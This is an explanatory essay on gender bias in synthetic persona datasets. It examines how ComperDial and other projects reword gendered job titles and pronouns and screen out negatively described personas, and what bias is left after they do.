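# Neutral wording and the removal of negative traits in synthetic persona datasets: what they fix and what bias remains

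## Persona datasets and how one of them was cleaned

In research on language models, a persona is a short description of an invented person. It usually gives a job and a few traits or habits, and sometimes a name, age and family. A persona dataset is a collection of these descriptions. Their form varies widely. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 studies and found first-person statements ("I am a woman. I have 2 kids"), instructions for the model to act as a particular person, bare preferences, profiles from real chats and rows of survey answers.

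One use of persona datasets is training chatbots. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers write 1,155 personas of at least five sentences each. They then paired workers, gave each one a random persona, and asked them to chat. The resulting dataset, Persona-Chat, contains 10,907 dialogues, and later datasets copy its format.

Personas also bring variety to synthetic training data, which is text that a model writes to train other models. A model asked repeatedly for a mathematics problem tends to return much the same one, but asking for a problem that suits a removals driver or a chemist produces something different. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea with Persona Hub, a collection of about a billion personas that a model inferred from web pages. The chipmaker NVIDIA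 has its own collection, Nemotron-Personas, with about 53 million personas that follow the population statistics of seven countries. The American part, *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (NVIDIA, 2025), has 6 million. *Designing Nemotron-Personas* (Meyer and Corneil) describes how the company uses the collection to train its Nemotron models. A persona may play the user in a practice conversation, vary the story around a logic puzzle, or supply the voice for a request that the model should refuse.

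Other researchers use personas to simulate people. They give a model a persona, ask it a survey question and record the answer. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) calls these simulated respondents "silicon samples". *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records used to simulate people who answer surveys, talk to chatbots and try out websites and apps. In a controlled study of 400 trials, these simulated people expressed an assigned behaviour, or correctly suppressed it, 91.5% of the time. The contents of a persona are therefore likely to affect the model's behaviour.

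Gender is the most common social attribute in this work, appearing in 25 of the 63 studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed, ahead of age and of race or ethnicity. Only 35% of the studies discussed whether their personas represented anyone in particular. To keep gender bias out, some makers of persona data use neutral rewriting, which replaces gender markers (words that indicate gender by their meaning or form, such as "she", "policeman" or "actress") with gender-neutral forms. They also use negative screening, which leaves out personas that describe a person unfavourably. Both are kinds of lexical debiasing, the attempt to reduce bias by changing or deleting words.

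### How a job comes to carry a gender

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. At each step it assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that did. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. Over a large body of text, the average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 80 of every 100 sentences that open with "The nurse said that" continue with "she" and the other 20 with "he", the penalty is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 0.8 and "he" a probability of 0.2. The model can therefore learn to associate nurses with women without anyone writing a rule that says so.

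A model can also link two words through a third. If "nurse" often appears near "caring", and "caring" often appears near "she" in texts about mothers, the model can represent "nurse" and "she" as related even if they never appear in the same sentence. Deleting "she" from every sentence about nurses would remove the direct link but not the one through "caring".

Gender bias is a systematic difference in how a text or a model depicts or treats people of different genders. In persona data it can sit in four places, and a dataset may be clean in one of them and not in the others:

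- The words. A persona that begins "I am a policeman" states a gender outright, and a search for gender markers will find it.
- The context. "I am a police officer. I served in the military" contains no gender marker, yet many readers will picture a man, because most soldiers are men. Military service works here as a proxy, a fact that states no gender but makes one more likely. First names are proxies too, and very strong ones.
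- The distribution of people. If nine in ten police officers in a dataset have male names, every single persona may be unobjectionable and the collection still ties the job to men. Only a count over the whole dataset brings this out. To call the result skewed, one also needs a reference distribution, that is, population figures to hold it against.
- The behaviour of the trained model. Given a persona of no stated gender, a model may still write "he".

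A model's behaviour needs to be examined separately from its training data because it does not simply copy that data. Some evidence is consistent with copying. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), 22 models completed neutral prompts about occupations, and their choice of "he" or "she" tended to follow the stereotype of the job. They rarely used "they". The results in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) are less clear-cut. The researchers had successive versions of OLMo 3, a fully open family of models, write stories about personas with an occupation and an education but no gender. Compared with the American workforce, the model made too many of these people women, except in heavily male-dominated jobs. Each stage of post-training, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, further raised the odds of a female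 character. Yet the texts for one of those stages, supervised fine-tuning, had only a 7.7% surplus of female words, which the researchers judge too small to explain the size of the effect. A count of gendered words in a training set is therefore a poor predictor of gender bias in the model's output.

A model's behaviour can also shape the wording of the next dataset, as it did in Persona Hub. Ge and colleagues gave a model a piece of web text and asked it who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. In one printed example, the text was a textbook passage on linear independence that mentions no person. The model returned a mathematics enthusiast whose description includes the sentence "She is likely engaged in studying". From an abstract about superconductors, it produced a physicist referred to as "He". In both examples the model added a gender that the source text lacked, but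 two examples don't establish a pattern, and the female mathematics enthusiast runs against the usual stereotype.

### PeaCoK, the source of the roles

ComperDial, a dataset from Sony and the Swiss university EPFL, applies both cleaning steps on a small scale. Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues (2024) built it to test programs that score chatbot replies, a purpose that had little to do with gender. They needed natural conversations for these tests, so they needed personas for their role-players. The dialogues also served as test material for a 2023 competition on AIcrowd, a site that hosts machine-learning contests.

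The jobs and traits in ComperDial come from PeaCoK, a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as two items joined by a labelled link. In PeaCoK, the first item, called the head, is a role such as "I am a waiter", and the second, called the tail, is an attribute such as "get tips from customers". The link's label is one of five aspects of a person: characteristics, routines or habits, goals or plans, experiences, and relationships.

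In *PeaCoK*, Gao, Borges and colleagues (2023) first compiled a list of roles. They searched ATOMIC 2020, an existing graph of everyday knowledge, for entities capable of doing something, removed animals using a Wiktionary list, and manually removed entries that were too generic ("man") or unreal ("devil"). They then added more specific variants, such as an actor who acts in movies, which brought the total to about 3,800 roles.

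PeaCoK's attributes came partly from ATOMIC 2020 and from COMET, a model trained on it, and partly from InstructGPT-3, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. InstructGPT-3 produced 61,434 of the 102,097 facts in the finished graph (60%), so most of PeaCoK is the output of a language model, with whatever associations that model had learned.

InstructGPT-3 was prompted to guess a trait, habit, goal, experience or relationship "which can distinguish this person from others". This comes close to requesting stereotypes, if a stereotype is a general belief about what people of a group are like or do. Human and machine annotators labelled 92.4% of the model's attributes as distinctive of the role, compared with 65% of those from the older graph. The groups here are occupations, so these figures don't directly show gender stereotyping. But much of what people believe about ranchers or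 bodyguards they also believe about men, so a graph that collects beliefs about occupations will also collect many beliefs about gender.

Some of the gendered expressions that ComperDial later neutralised may have a simpler source, the five handwritten examples that each prompt gave the model to imitate. One example pairs the clue "I am an alert person", which fits anybody, with the goal "to keep his children safe". Under relationships, the same person wants to "keep his friends safe". A model that imitates such examples can easily copy the "his" along with the format.

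Two crowdworkers then judged whether each attribute fitted its role and under which aspect, and InstructGPT-3 provided a third vote where they disagreed. When experts re-annotated 825 facts by hand, the majority labels had an average accuracy of 0.874. This is evidence of the labels' quality but doesn't measure gender bias, since an attribute that fits its role well can be a stereotype for that very reason.

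To limit harmful content, Gao and colleagues filtered out stereotypical and harmful roles by hand, prompted the model for optimistic attributes, and had two workers check each attribute for toxicity. They concede that none of these safeguards is perfect.

### What the ComperDial team did with the roles

Wakaki and colleagues describe their own cleaning in a single paragraph. It went like this:

1. They selected a head persona from PeaCoK. If it gave a negative impression, they skipped it. Their examples are "forger" and "dishonest person".
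2. For the role that they kept, they took one attribute from each of up to eight aspects and put it into a sentence template. Eight comes from four aspects (characteristic, routine or habit, goal or plan, experience), each with and without a relationship to other people. Where sentences contradicted each other, they corrected them.
3. They changed gendered expressions to neutral ones. Their example is "police man", which became "police officer".

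The team gives no word list or written criterion for any of this, so readers cannot tell how it distinguished negative roles from merely unglamorous ones. The two examples also suggest that PeaCoK's earlier filter had let some disreputable characters through.

In one footnote, the team say that some words have to stay because no alternative exists, and give "king" and "queen" as examples. "Monarch" would work in many sentences, though it loses the difference between the two. In another footnote, they advise anyone who asks workers to play a type of person whom people generally feel negatively about to check first that the workers are comfortable with it. At least part of the motive for negative screening was therefore consideration for the forty people who had to speak as these characters, which is a good reason but unrelated to what a model learns.

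In the main text, Wakaki and colleagues present the three operations as a way to get better profiles. In an appendix on ethics, they list the same operations as precautions against attributes or dialogues "with negative connotations". They say they cannot guarantee success, and they do not claim to have removed gender bias.

The paper reports no measurement of how the cleaning affected gender bias. Its main text includes no count of skipped roles or replaced words, and no comparison of the profiles before and after cleaning. The appendix on analysis covers chatbot replies that score well individually but are long-winded over a whole conversation. According to the ethics appendix, four workers read all the dialogues before release, and the team excluded anything that even one of them flagged as a possible ethical problem. This is a reasonable filter for offensive content, but it doesn't provide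 a figure for gender. The paper's numbers concern its main subject, the agreement between automatic scores and human raters. Readers can assess the effect of the cleaning on gender only from the procedure and the few personas in print.

### A hidden gender and a visible name

PeaCoK's roles have no names or ages, but two strangers getting to know each other need both. So the team added a block of what they call fictional personal information, which reintroduced gender.

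The steps are in an appendix. The team first gave each role an age from a range that suited it, such as 20 to 50 for a nurse or a pastry chef and 15 to 18 for a high school athlete. They then picked a role at random, assigned it a gender, and drew a name from lists of popular names by gender and decade of birth. A fifty-year-old could be named Michael or Jennifer, and a ten-year-old Jacob or Isabella. Finally, they added a sentence about family that matched the age, such as "I have a brother" or "My son was recently born". The finished block reads "My name is X. I'm Y years old", followed by the family sentence. It does not state the gender, which the team kept as hidden information because they needed it to choose the name.

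The ComperDial team took "man" out of "police man", but in a separate step it added first names, such as Michael or Jennifer, that usually reveal the persona's gender to any reader. The names come from lists with two columns, male and female, so every persona has one of two genders. First names also affect language models' predictions. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports on more than 12 million prompts to four models, which had to predict a person's occupation. For occupations with a gender skew, the models were right more often when the first name matched the skew.

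The paper prints one pair of personas in full. Johnathon is a 46-year-old rancher who lives with only his older brother. He tends cattle, sells them to the butcher, and hopes to pass the ranch on to his children. His trait is "rugged individualism". Kristy is a 25-year-old bodyguard with a sister in the USA. She served in the military, has a black belt in karate, and intends to protect her clients. Her trait is "strength". Each persona combines two PeaCoK profiles and so has a second role. Johnathon also runs relay races, and Kristy travels.

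After the neutral rewriting, neither profile contains anything objectionable, and no job title or trait in them states a gender. Without the two names, though, many readers would probably take both characters for men, the bodyguard perhaps more readily than the rancher. The conversation that follows contains a small hint of this. The worker who played Johnathon could not see the other profile, called the bodyguard "buddy", and signed off with "Hope you have a great future, man." This is weak evidence, since both "buddy" and "man" can address anyone in casual English. Still, the rewriting covered only the profiles, and the role-players chose their own words.

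Kristy is an interesting bodyguard for another reason. If the team assigned genders by chance, that one decision did more to loosen the tie between jobs and genders than all of the rewording. With a fair draw,

P(woman | bodyguard) = P(woman | nurse) = P(woman) = 1/2.

The occupation-gender association, meaning how much more often a job and a gender occur together than they would if they were independent, is then zero by construction. Rewording cannot achieve this. If the team had instead matched names to expectations and called nine in ten police officers Michael or James, changing "police man" to "police officer" in every profile would have left that proportion unchanged. A title like "bodyguard" has no gender marker to reword.

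The team probably assigned gender at random, though they never say so explicitly. In the appendix, they write that they "randomly pick a head persona" and "assign a gender", but "randomly" describes the choice of role, and they give no rule for choosing the gender. In the main text, they explain that a finished persona consists of one block of personal information and two PeaCoK profiles, and that they selected and combined these items at random. Taken literally, this makes gender independent of job however the team first chose the gender, because a block with the name Kristy could be paired with any role that suits her age.

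The printed pair is weak evidence for the same conclusion. One persona fits the stereotype of the job and the other goes against it. If each name had an even chance of matching the stereotype, that outcome would come up one time in four. If names matched it nine times in ten, the outcome would come up about one time in eleven (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The pair is therefore nearly three times as likely under chance, but two personas are very few, and this example may have been picked because it was lively.

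A fair draw balances jobs between genders only on average over many draws. ComperDial's scored benchmark contains 15 dialogues, so it has at most 30 personas, and a job that occurs once belongs entirely to one gender. The team also corrected contradictions after combining the parts, because they wanted profiles that "fit real-life scenarios". In their example, a 25-year-old has worked for a company for 20 years, and they changed the personal information to fit the job. An editor with that instruction might question a female bodyguard, although Wakaki and colleagues report no such case, and Kristy remained a bodyguard. The draw also leaves the attributes unchanged, so a bodyguard gets strength and military service from PeaCoK whatever the persona's name.

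### The argument for cleaning the words

Wakaki and colleagues give no argument that edits of this kind reduce gender bias, and given their aims they did not need one. Anyone who relies on the edits for that purpose does. It takes three premises:

1. Language models learn associations between gender and other things from the text that they train on.
2. In persona text, these associations sit in gendered words and negative descriptions.
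3. Changing or deleting those words removes the associations.

If all three hold, a model trained on cleaned personas will not learn gender bias from them. The edits are also practical because they take little work, anyone can inspect them one by one, and nobody has to know or guess the gender of the people in the data to make them.

The first premise is the best supported. It follows from the way training works, and the pronoun choices in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* match what it predicts. The results for OLMo 3 qualify it, since a surplus of 7.7% in the data went with a much larger shift in the model, so something other than the count of gendered words must have contributed. The premise also falls short of what most people want from the conclusion, because persona data usually reaches a model that has already trained on an enormous amount of other text. Entrants in the ComperDial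 competition, for example, could build on GPT-3.5, which had already learned about bodyguards from other text before it was given Kristy's persona. Clean personas would add no new bias to such a model but would leave its existing bias in place.

The argument depends mostly on premise two, and the printed personas are evidence against it. Kristy's military service and Johnathon's rugged individualism are neither gendered words nor negative descriptions; they are flattering, if anything. The part about negative descriptions is even weaker. The word "forger" doesn't state a gender, so leaving out forgers can change what a model learns from a dataset about men and women only if unfavourable roles, or the traits that go with them, are assigned to one gender more than the other. That may well be true of some datasets, but it has to be checked for each one, and Wakaki and colleagues did not check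 it for theirs.

The third premise can be false even when the second is true. "Police officer" is a neutral term, but in a large share of the training sentences that contain it, the officer is a "he". Rewriting the persona removes its gender but can't change what the model has learned about police officers, and that determines whether the model supplies a gender anyway.

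## Rewriting gendered job titles and pronouns

Changing "police man" to "police officer", as the ComperDial team did, is the easiest kind of neutral rewriting. English job titles state or suggest gender in other ways too, and each way leaves an editor with a different problem:

- Paired titles. "Policeman" and "policewoman" differ only in their endings, and "police officer" can replace both.
- Feminine derivatives. "Actress", "comedienne" and "usherette" add an ending to a word that already names the job. Editors usually drop the ending, which leaves "actor", a word that some readers still take to mean a man.
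- Marked exceptions. Writers say "male nurse" or "female lawyer" when the person's gender goes against expectation. Leavy, Meaney and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Learning Data Sets*, found that in 2009 *The Guardian* put "male" mainly before jobs that women shared or mostly held. An editor can delete "male", but the persona then loses the one word that contradicted the stereotype.
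- Titles with no accepted neutral form. The ComperDial team left "king" and "queen" alone for this reason.
- Unmarked titles with a strong stereotype. "Nurse" contains no gender marker, so rewriting never touches it. Yet the association can be strong enough to override an explicit pronoun. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a model had to continue a story about "the nurse and his partner", and in some continuations it made the nurse a woman anyway.

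### The steps, on one persona

A rewriting program has to do six things with this invented third-person persona: "Maria Zimmerman is a policewoman. She runs every morning and trains her dog. Her colleagues trust her."

1. Find the gendered terms. The program looks up each word in a list, or searches for endings such as "-man" and "-woman". A search by ending returns both "policewoman" and "Zimmerman". Cruder matching does worse: Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, a project that swaps the genders in classic novels, reports that a few naive lines of code turn "manor" into "womanor".
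2. Exclude names. "Zimmerman" stays.
3. Choose a replacement. "Policeperson" isn't English, so the list needs a separate entry that gives "police officer". Sometimes the article has to change too, as when "a hitman" becomes "an assassin".
4. Fix the plurals. Had the persona mentioned "policewomen", the program would need "police officers". Draelos's first version formed plurals by rule and produced "mans", so the final version lists every plural and possessive separately.
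5. Rewrite the pronouns and their verbs. "She" becomes singular "they", and the verbs that belonged to "she" take the plural form: "run", "train". To find those verbs, the program uses a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence.
6. Resolve "her". Before a noun it becomes "their" ("their dog"), and as an object it becomes "them" ("trust them"). "His" has a similar ambiguity between "their" and "theirs".

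The result is "Maria Zimmerman is a police officer. They run every morning and train their dog. Their colleagues trust them." The first name still indicates gender. ComperDial's profiles are in the first person, so the last two steps matter less there than in a collection like Persona Hub, where descriptions can contain "he" and "she".

Two 2021 papers automated the pronoun steps, but they used different methods to decide whether "her" should become "them" or "their". *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) generated both versions of the sentence and kept the one to which GPT-2, a small language model, assigned the higher probability. *NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) used a parser and a part-of-speech tagger. Both methods make mistakes. The NeuTral Rewriter's rules turned "He saw her run fast" into "They saw their run fast", presumably because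 "run" can also be a noun. Sun and colleagues' rules failed to change the second verb in a sentence about a woman who sings and dances, producing "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark."

Each team then applied its rules to millions of sentences and trained a neural network on the resulting pairs, so that the network could learn to do the task without the parser. They measured the word error rate, which is roughly the share of words that differ from a human editor's version. On Sun and colleagues' test sentences, the rate was 12.40% before rewriting, 0.63% with the rules and 0.99% with the network. On the NeuTral Rewriter's Reddit sentences, it was 0.52% with the rules and 0.02% with the network. The test sets differ, so the two systems can't be compared using these figures. Sun and colleagues also found that both their methods made more mistakes on sentences about women. Their rules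 made errors with "her", and about 70% of the gendered sentences in their network's training data were masculine.

### Why a second person breaks the pronoun step

If Maria's description says "She called her brother because he had lost his keys, and she drove him home," the program returns "They called their brother because they had lost their keys, and they drove them home." The new version makes it unclear who lost the keys and who drove, because "they" replaces both "she" and "he," which had distinguished Maria from her brother.

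Sun and colleagues tried to leave out sentences about more than one person by discarding any that contained both masculine and feminine pronouns. This filter misses sentences about two people of the same gender and sentences where the second person has no pronoun, as in one of their examples, "Does she know what happened to her friend?" The NeuTral Rewriter accepts sentences about two people but converts every pronoun in them, so it cannot make Maria "they" and leave her brother "he". Vanmassenhove and colleagues name this as future work.

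The low error rates don't measure the lost clarity, because the human editors' versions also use "they". The NeuTral Rewriter's network made no errors on one test set, which includes the sentence "The laborer handed the application to the editor because she wanted the job." Changing "she" to "they" adds a reading in which both people wanted the job, but this ambiguity isn't counted as an error.

Readers find it hard to tell who "they" refers to. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, anyone of a certain kind, or one particular person. The more accurate half averaged 78.5%, while the best language model reached 94.5%. Hartmann chose equal numbers of the three uses, so readers would make fewer mistakes with ordinary text. But rewritten personas depend on "they" for one particular person, which is the rare use. Switching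 to "they" is therefore risky in personas that mention parents, partners or children, and an editor may do better to repeat a name or a noun such as "the officer".

### Three word lists and their disagreements

The replacement lists differ greatly in size. Sun and colleagues print eleven entries, one of which mistakenly replaces the singular "policewoman" with the plural "police officers". The NeuTral Rewriter has 91 pairs, which follow the European Parliament's guidelines on gender-neutral language. They cover job titles, feminine derivatives and the generic use of "man", as in "man-made". *From Showgirls to Performers* (Bartl and Leavy, 2024) has the largest list, with 692 pairs.

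Bartl and Leavy started from text rather than from guidelines. They took 200 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages that developers use to train language models. In it they searched for singular nouns with the endings "-man", "-woman", "-boy", "-girl", "-manship" and "-womanship", or with "man-", "woman-", "boy-" or "girl-" at the front. For "man-" they insisted on the hyphen, because otherwise the search returned words like "manager" and "mandate". Three rounds of checking followed:

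1. They went through the results by hand and removed false hits such as "ramen", misspellings and surnames. This left 663 words.
2. They looked up each word in BabelNet, an online dictionary that combines several others, and dropped those without an entry. This removed much slang and left 417.
3. They removed the remaining names and unrelated words, such as "boycott", and added missing masculine counterparts of feminine words. About 355 remained.

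Bartl and Leavy then wrote one neutral form for each word and added the plurals. Their method finds rare words that nobody would think to list, but it misses gendered words without one of the chosen affixes. Their catalogue lacks "waitress" and "stewardess" for this reason, so they combined it with the NeuTral Rewriter's list when they cleaned text. Neither resource has a rule for "male nurse".

Some of their neutral forms are doubtful. "Womanly" becomes "feminine", which is just as gendered. An "almsman", someone who lives on charity, becomes a "medical social worker". A "man-eater" becomes a "cannibal", and since the program ignores context, that includes tigers. Bartl and Leavy acknowledge that such replacement can produce nonsense, and they don't present their choices as definitive. No official list exists, and the three lists agree on little beyond "police officer":

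| Original | Sun and colleagues | Vanmassenhove and colleagues | Bartl and Leavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| policeman | police officer | police officer | police officer |
| chairman | chair | chairperson | chairperson |
| anchorman | – | anchor | anchorperson |
| forewoman | – | supervisor | foreperson |
| congresswoman | – | member of congress | congressperson |

Most of these differences are a matter of taste, but the replacement for "waitress" can affect how gendered a dataset appears. The appendix to *NeuTral Rewriter* gives "waiter", while Bartl and Leavy describe the same list as giving "server". *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) also uses "server". "Waiter" and "actor" extend the old masculine word to everyone, which works only if readers accept it as neutral. You et al. evidently don't, since the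 word list they use to measure gender in a model's output counts both as masculine. A dataset cleaned by changing "waitress" to "waiter" would therefore seem more masculine than before when measured with that list.

### What merging two titles does to the statistics

When "police officer" replaces both "policeman" and "policewoman", a model sees one word in all the contexts where it used to see two. How much each old word contributes depends on how common it was. In Bartl and Leavy's sample of OpenWebText2, "spokesman" occurs 44,004 times and "spokeswoman" 14,044 times. "Policeman" occurs 3,015 times and "policewoman" 151 times. With *n*ₘ and *n*𝒻 for the masculine and feminine counts, the masculine share is

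*w* = *n*ₘ / (*n*ₘ + *n*𝒻),

and the chance of finding the neutral word in a given context is

P(context | neutral) = *w* · P(context | masculine) + (1 − *w*) · P(context | feminine).

For "spokesperson", *w* is 44,004 / 58,048, or about 76%. For "police officer", it is 3,015 / 3,166, or about 95%. Suppose 10% of the sentences with "policeman" mention the army, but only 2% of those with "policewoman" do. After the merge, 9.6% of the rewritten sentences with "police officer" mention it, close to the 10% for "policeman". If "policeman" and "policewoman" had been equally common, the figure would be 6%.

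The calculation assumes that the surrounding text stays the same. Pronoun rewriting removes nearby uses of "he" and "she", but not mentions of the army. The calculation also omits sentences that already contained "police officer", which add their own contexts.

The 95% is a share of word uses, not of men. Writers also use masculine titles for women and for people whose gender they don't know. Leavy and colleagues found hardly any use of "statesperson" in *The Guardian*, although about 30% of British members of parliament were women. Some of the 44,004 uses of "spokesman" probably referred to women too, so some of the contexts that "spokesperson" inherits from "spokesman" were not about men.

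A test in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* is consistent with this account of inherited contexts. Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) gave language models sentences about groups such as "athletes", followed by a second sentence that referred to some of them as "men", "women" or "people". After a neutral noun, Qwen2.5 assigned "men" about three times the probability of "women". The test can't show that inherited contexts are the cause, since "men" may simply be the more likely word in such sentences.

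Rewriting fixes several problems with the words themselves. It removes masculine defaults, such as "chairman" for anyone who runs a meeting or "mankind" for all people. Leavy and colleagues cite research going back to the 1970s which found that readers don't perceive such terms as inclusive. Rewriting also removes unnecessary gender marking, since policewomen and policemen do the same job and most sentences about their work don't need to distinguish them. Replacing "spokesman" and "spokeswoman" with a neutral title also gives people who are neither men nor women a title that fits them. Counterfactual augmentation, which adds copies of texts with the genders swapped, doesn't achieve this because each copy still uses one of the same two genders.

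The merge also removes information. Once every "policewoman" becomes a "police officer", nobody can count how many of the officers in the original data were described as women. Dataset makers who want to check for bias later should keep the original text.

### Rewriting by language model

A language model can do all six steps at once, without a word list or a parser. You et al. used Llama-3.3-70B to write neutral versions of existing sentences about men and women. Their prompt gives sample replacements ("policewoman" to "police officer", "waitress" to "server") and also asks for neutral first names, such as Alex or Taylor in place of Mary or John, which the word lists leave unchanged. The best prompt was 96% accurate on 100 sentences that the researchers had annotated by hand. Most of the errors were minor over-neutralisations, in which the model changed more than it needed to.

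The prompt also includes instructions that go well beyond gender markers. One replaces "uncle" with "relative", which loses the kind of relation. Another replaces adjectives that are "stereotypically gender-coded", so that a "daring boy" becomes an "adventurous child" and an "emotional woman" becomes a "sentimental person". This changes the character's traits, which are the content of persona data. Which traits count as gendered also depends on the associations the model learned in training. The benefit is unclear too, since "sentimental" is hardly less stereotyped than "emotional".

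*Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further, using a DeepSeek model to extract the stereotype from each source text and write a fair counterpart. For the stereotype that women lack technical competence, the counterpart describes such competence as a matter of individual skill. This suits the paper's aim of training a model away from stereotypes, but the new text makes a different claim from the old one, so applying the method to personas would create new characters.

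Models can also miss changes they should make. In July 2026, Draelos asked ChatGPT to swap only the gendered words in the opening of *The Great Gatsby*. It changed the gender of the narrator's dog but not that of the Finnish woman who makes his bed and cooks his breakfast. Draelos attributes this to gender bias, which is plausible, though one sentence isn't enough evidence to rule out an ordinary mistake. The task was to swap genders, not neutralise them, but such an omission would harm either task. In a large dataset it would be worse than a random error, because the remaining gendered words would be concentrated where they match stereotypes.

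The wording of the instruction matters too. In *Do language models practice what they preach?*, Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested nine models, all now old, on choices such as "congressperson" or "congresswoman". When the prompt asked for "correct" or "natural" language, most models chose neutral forms at a rate closer to their rate under prompts for "traditional values" than to their rate under prompts for inclusive language. An instruction to make personas sound natural could therefore work against an instruction to make them neutral.

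Draelos's own program limits these risks by using rules to make all the changes. The model only answers a multiple-choice question about grammar, such as whether "her" should become "him" or "his", and a final rule checks that the answer is a permitted option. Only words on the list can change, so the program can miss a gendered word but can't rewrite a character. The same design would suit the choice between "them" and "their".

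### Languages with grammatical gender

None of the three word lists would carry over to German, where nouns, articles and adjectives all take a gender. An English persona can say "I am a police officer" without stating a gender, but a German one has to choose between "Polizist" and "Polizistin". The masculine form is traditionally the generic one, and *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) describes a similar generic masculine in Polish. German writers who want to include everyone often add a star or a colon inside the word, as in "Akademiker\*innen" (academics). Bartl and colleagues tested such forms only in the plural, because a singular article would reveal the gender.

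In other languages, rephrasing can avoid the problem. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports that larger models sometimes produced inclusive Italian, but often used the same method, adding "persona" ("person"). The rewriting could also lose information, as when "ricercatori" (researchers) became "persone che lavorano" (people who work). For French, *GeNRe* (2025) replaces masculine plurals with collective nouns, just as "the police" can replace "the policemen" in English. This is little help with personas, because each describes one person.

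## Screening out negatively described characters

Negative screening removes characters, whereas neutral rewriting only changes how they are described. ComperDial's rule is to skip any role that gives a negative impression, so who is excluded depends on the reader's reaction. The rule could exclude a criminal, a liar, someone with debts, or a member of a group the reader dislikes, and there are good reasons to treat these people differently from one another.

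### Four meanings of "negative"

- A wrongful role: "I am a forger." The persona does something that harms others. Whether to drop it depends on the use. A friendly chatbot has no need to be a forger, but a model that is learning to refuse requests for fake passports needs somebody to ask for one.
- A bad trait: "I am a dishonest person." A screen should catch this when the trait is the whole character, because a role-player or a model then has nothing else to work with. A single fault in a fuller description ("I told my sister I'd quit smoking, but I haven't") makes the person more believable and should stay.
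- A hardship: "I am in debt and I have diabetes." This is no criticism of the person, and a screen should leave it alone. If a role-player finds it distressing, the organisers can hand out a different persona without deleting this one.
- An identity that others look down on: "I am a gay man and I clean offices." A screen should never catch this. It should catch insults aimed at such people, which usually appear in some other persona's opinions.

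A good screen would therefore flag harmful conduct and insults, and ignore misfortune and identity. The common methods all have trouble with that distinction. The invented examples below show the typical error of each.

| Method | What it relies on | What it tends to miss | What it tends to remove wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | A reader's overall impression | Prejudices that the reader shares | Lawful jobs that the reader finds distasteful, such as debt collector |
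| Word list | Particular words | "I paint new Picassos and sell them as old ones" | "I prosecute forgers" |
| Sentiment score | The balance of pleasant and unpleasant words | "I charm lonely widows and enjoy their generous gifts" | "I comfort dying cancer patients" |
| Toxicity classifier | Resemblance to comments that people have labelled abusive | Dishonesty in polite language | "I am a gay man" |
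| Language model as judge | An instruction, plus associations from training | Faults that the instruction doesn't mention | Hardships, if the instruction only asks for "negative" personas |

The toxicity classifier's mistake comes from its training data, where abusive comments often mention gay people, Muslims or immigrants. A classifier can learn from this to treat any mention of these groups as a sign of abuse.

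Human judges are the usual standard for the other methods, but they disagree even about extreme cases. For *Toxic Text in Personas*, Salminen, Jung and colleagues (2021) picked out social media comments that the whole research team considered toxic, several of them threats of violence or insults against Muslims and Chinese people. Crowdworkers then rated the comments, and 46 of 300 ratings (15%) were "not toxic". For comments the team considered harmless, only 8 of 300 ratings differed from the team's view. People would probably disagree more about milder cases, such as a persona with an unglamorous job.

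Unlike a word list, a language model can distinguish a forger from a prosecutor of forgers. However, one model with one instruction applies the same bias to every persona, whereas the individual biases of ten workers screening a dataset partly cancel out.

### Reasons for screening

One reason to screen out negatively described characters is to keep role-players comfortable, which was a concern in ComperDial. Another is that a model may act out whatever its persona contains. Hostile personas also often include insults against a group, and a model trained on those personas is trained on the insults too.

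Salminen and colleagues measured how people react to such characters. They used personas of the kind companies use to picture their customers, with a photograph, interests and quotes from real users, based on the YouTube audience of a news channel. In a 2 by 2 design, they made a toxic and a non-toxic version of one male persona, Jiri, aged 30, and one female persona, Kayla, aged 32, by changing the quotes.

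The study had 496 British participants, two thirds of them women. Each saw one toxic and one non-toxic persona, always of different genders and in varying order, and imagined making a video for the audience that the persona represented. They then rated the persona on seven-point scales:

| Rating | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Likability | 4.59 | 1.86 |
| Empathy | 4.16 | 1.92 |
| Similarity to oneself | 3.73 | 1.59 |
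| Willingness to use | 4.50 | 2.74 |
| Credibility | 4.97 | 3.83 |

These very large differences support the case for screening wherever people have to work with a persona, though reading about a hateful character for a few minutes differs from speaking as one. Women reacted more strongly than men. Their willingness to use the persona fell from 4.67 to 2.49, while men's fell from 4.32 to 2.91. Credibility fell least, and 23.6% of participants found the toxic persona at least as credible as the non-toxic one.

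Salminen and colleagues also report that toxicity hurt the woman's ratings more than the man's, with the toxic Kayla scoring lower on likability, empathy and similarity. This would mean that leaving hostile text in a dataset hurts female characters more, but the paper's likability averages point the other way. The toxic Jiri scored 1.82 and the two toxic personas together averaged 1.86, so the toxic Kayla must have scored about 1.90. The non-toxic Jiri scored 4.91, which puts the non-toxic Kayla at about 4.3. Jiri therefore lost around 3.1 points and Kayla around 2.4. Most of the gender difference came from people liking the non-toxic Jiri more than the non-toxic Kayla.

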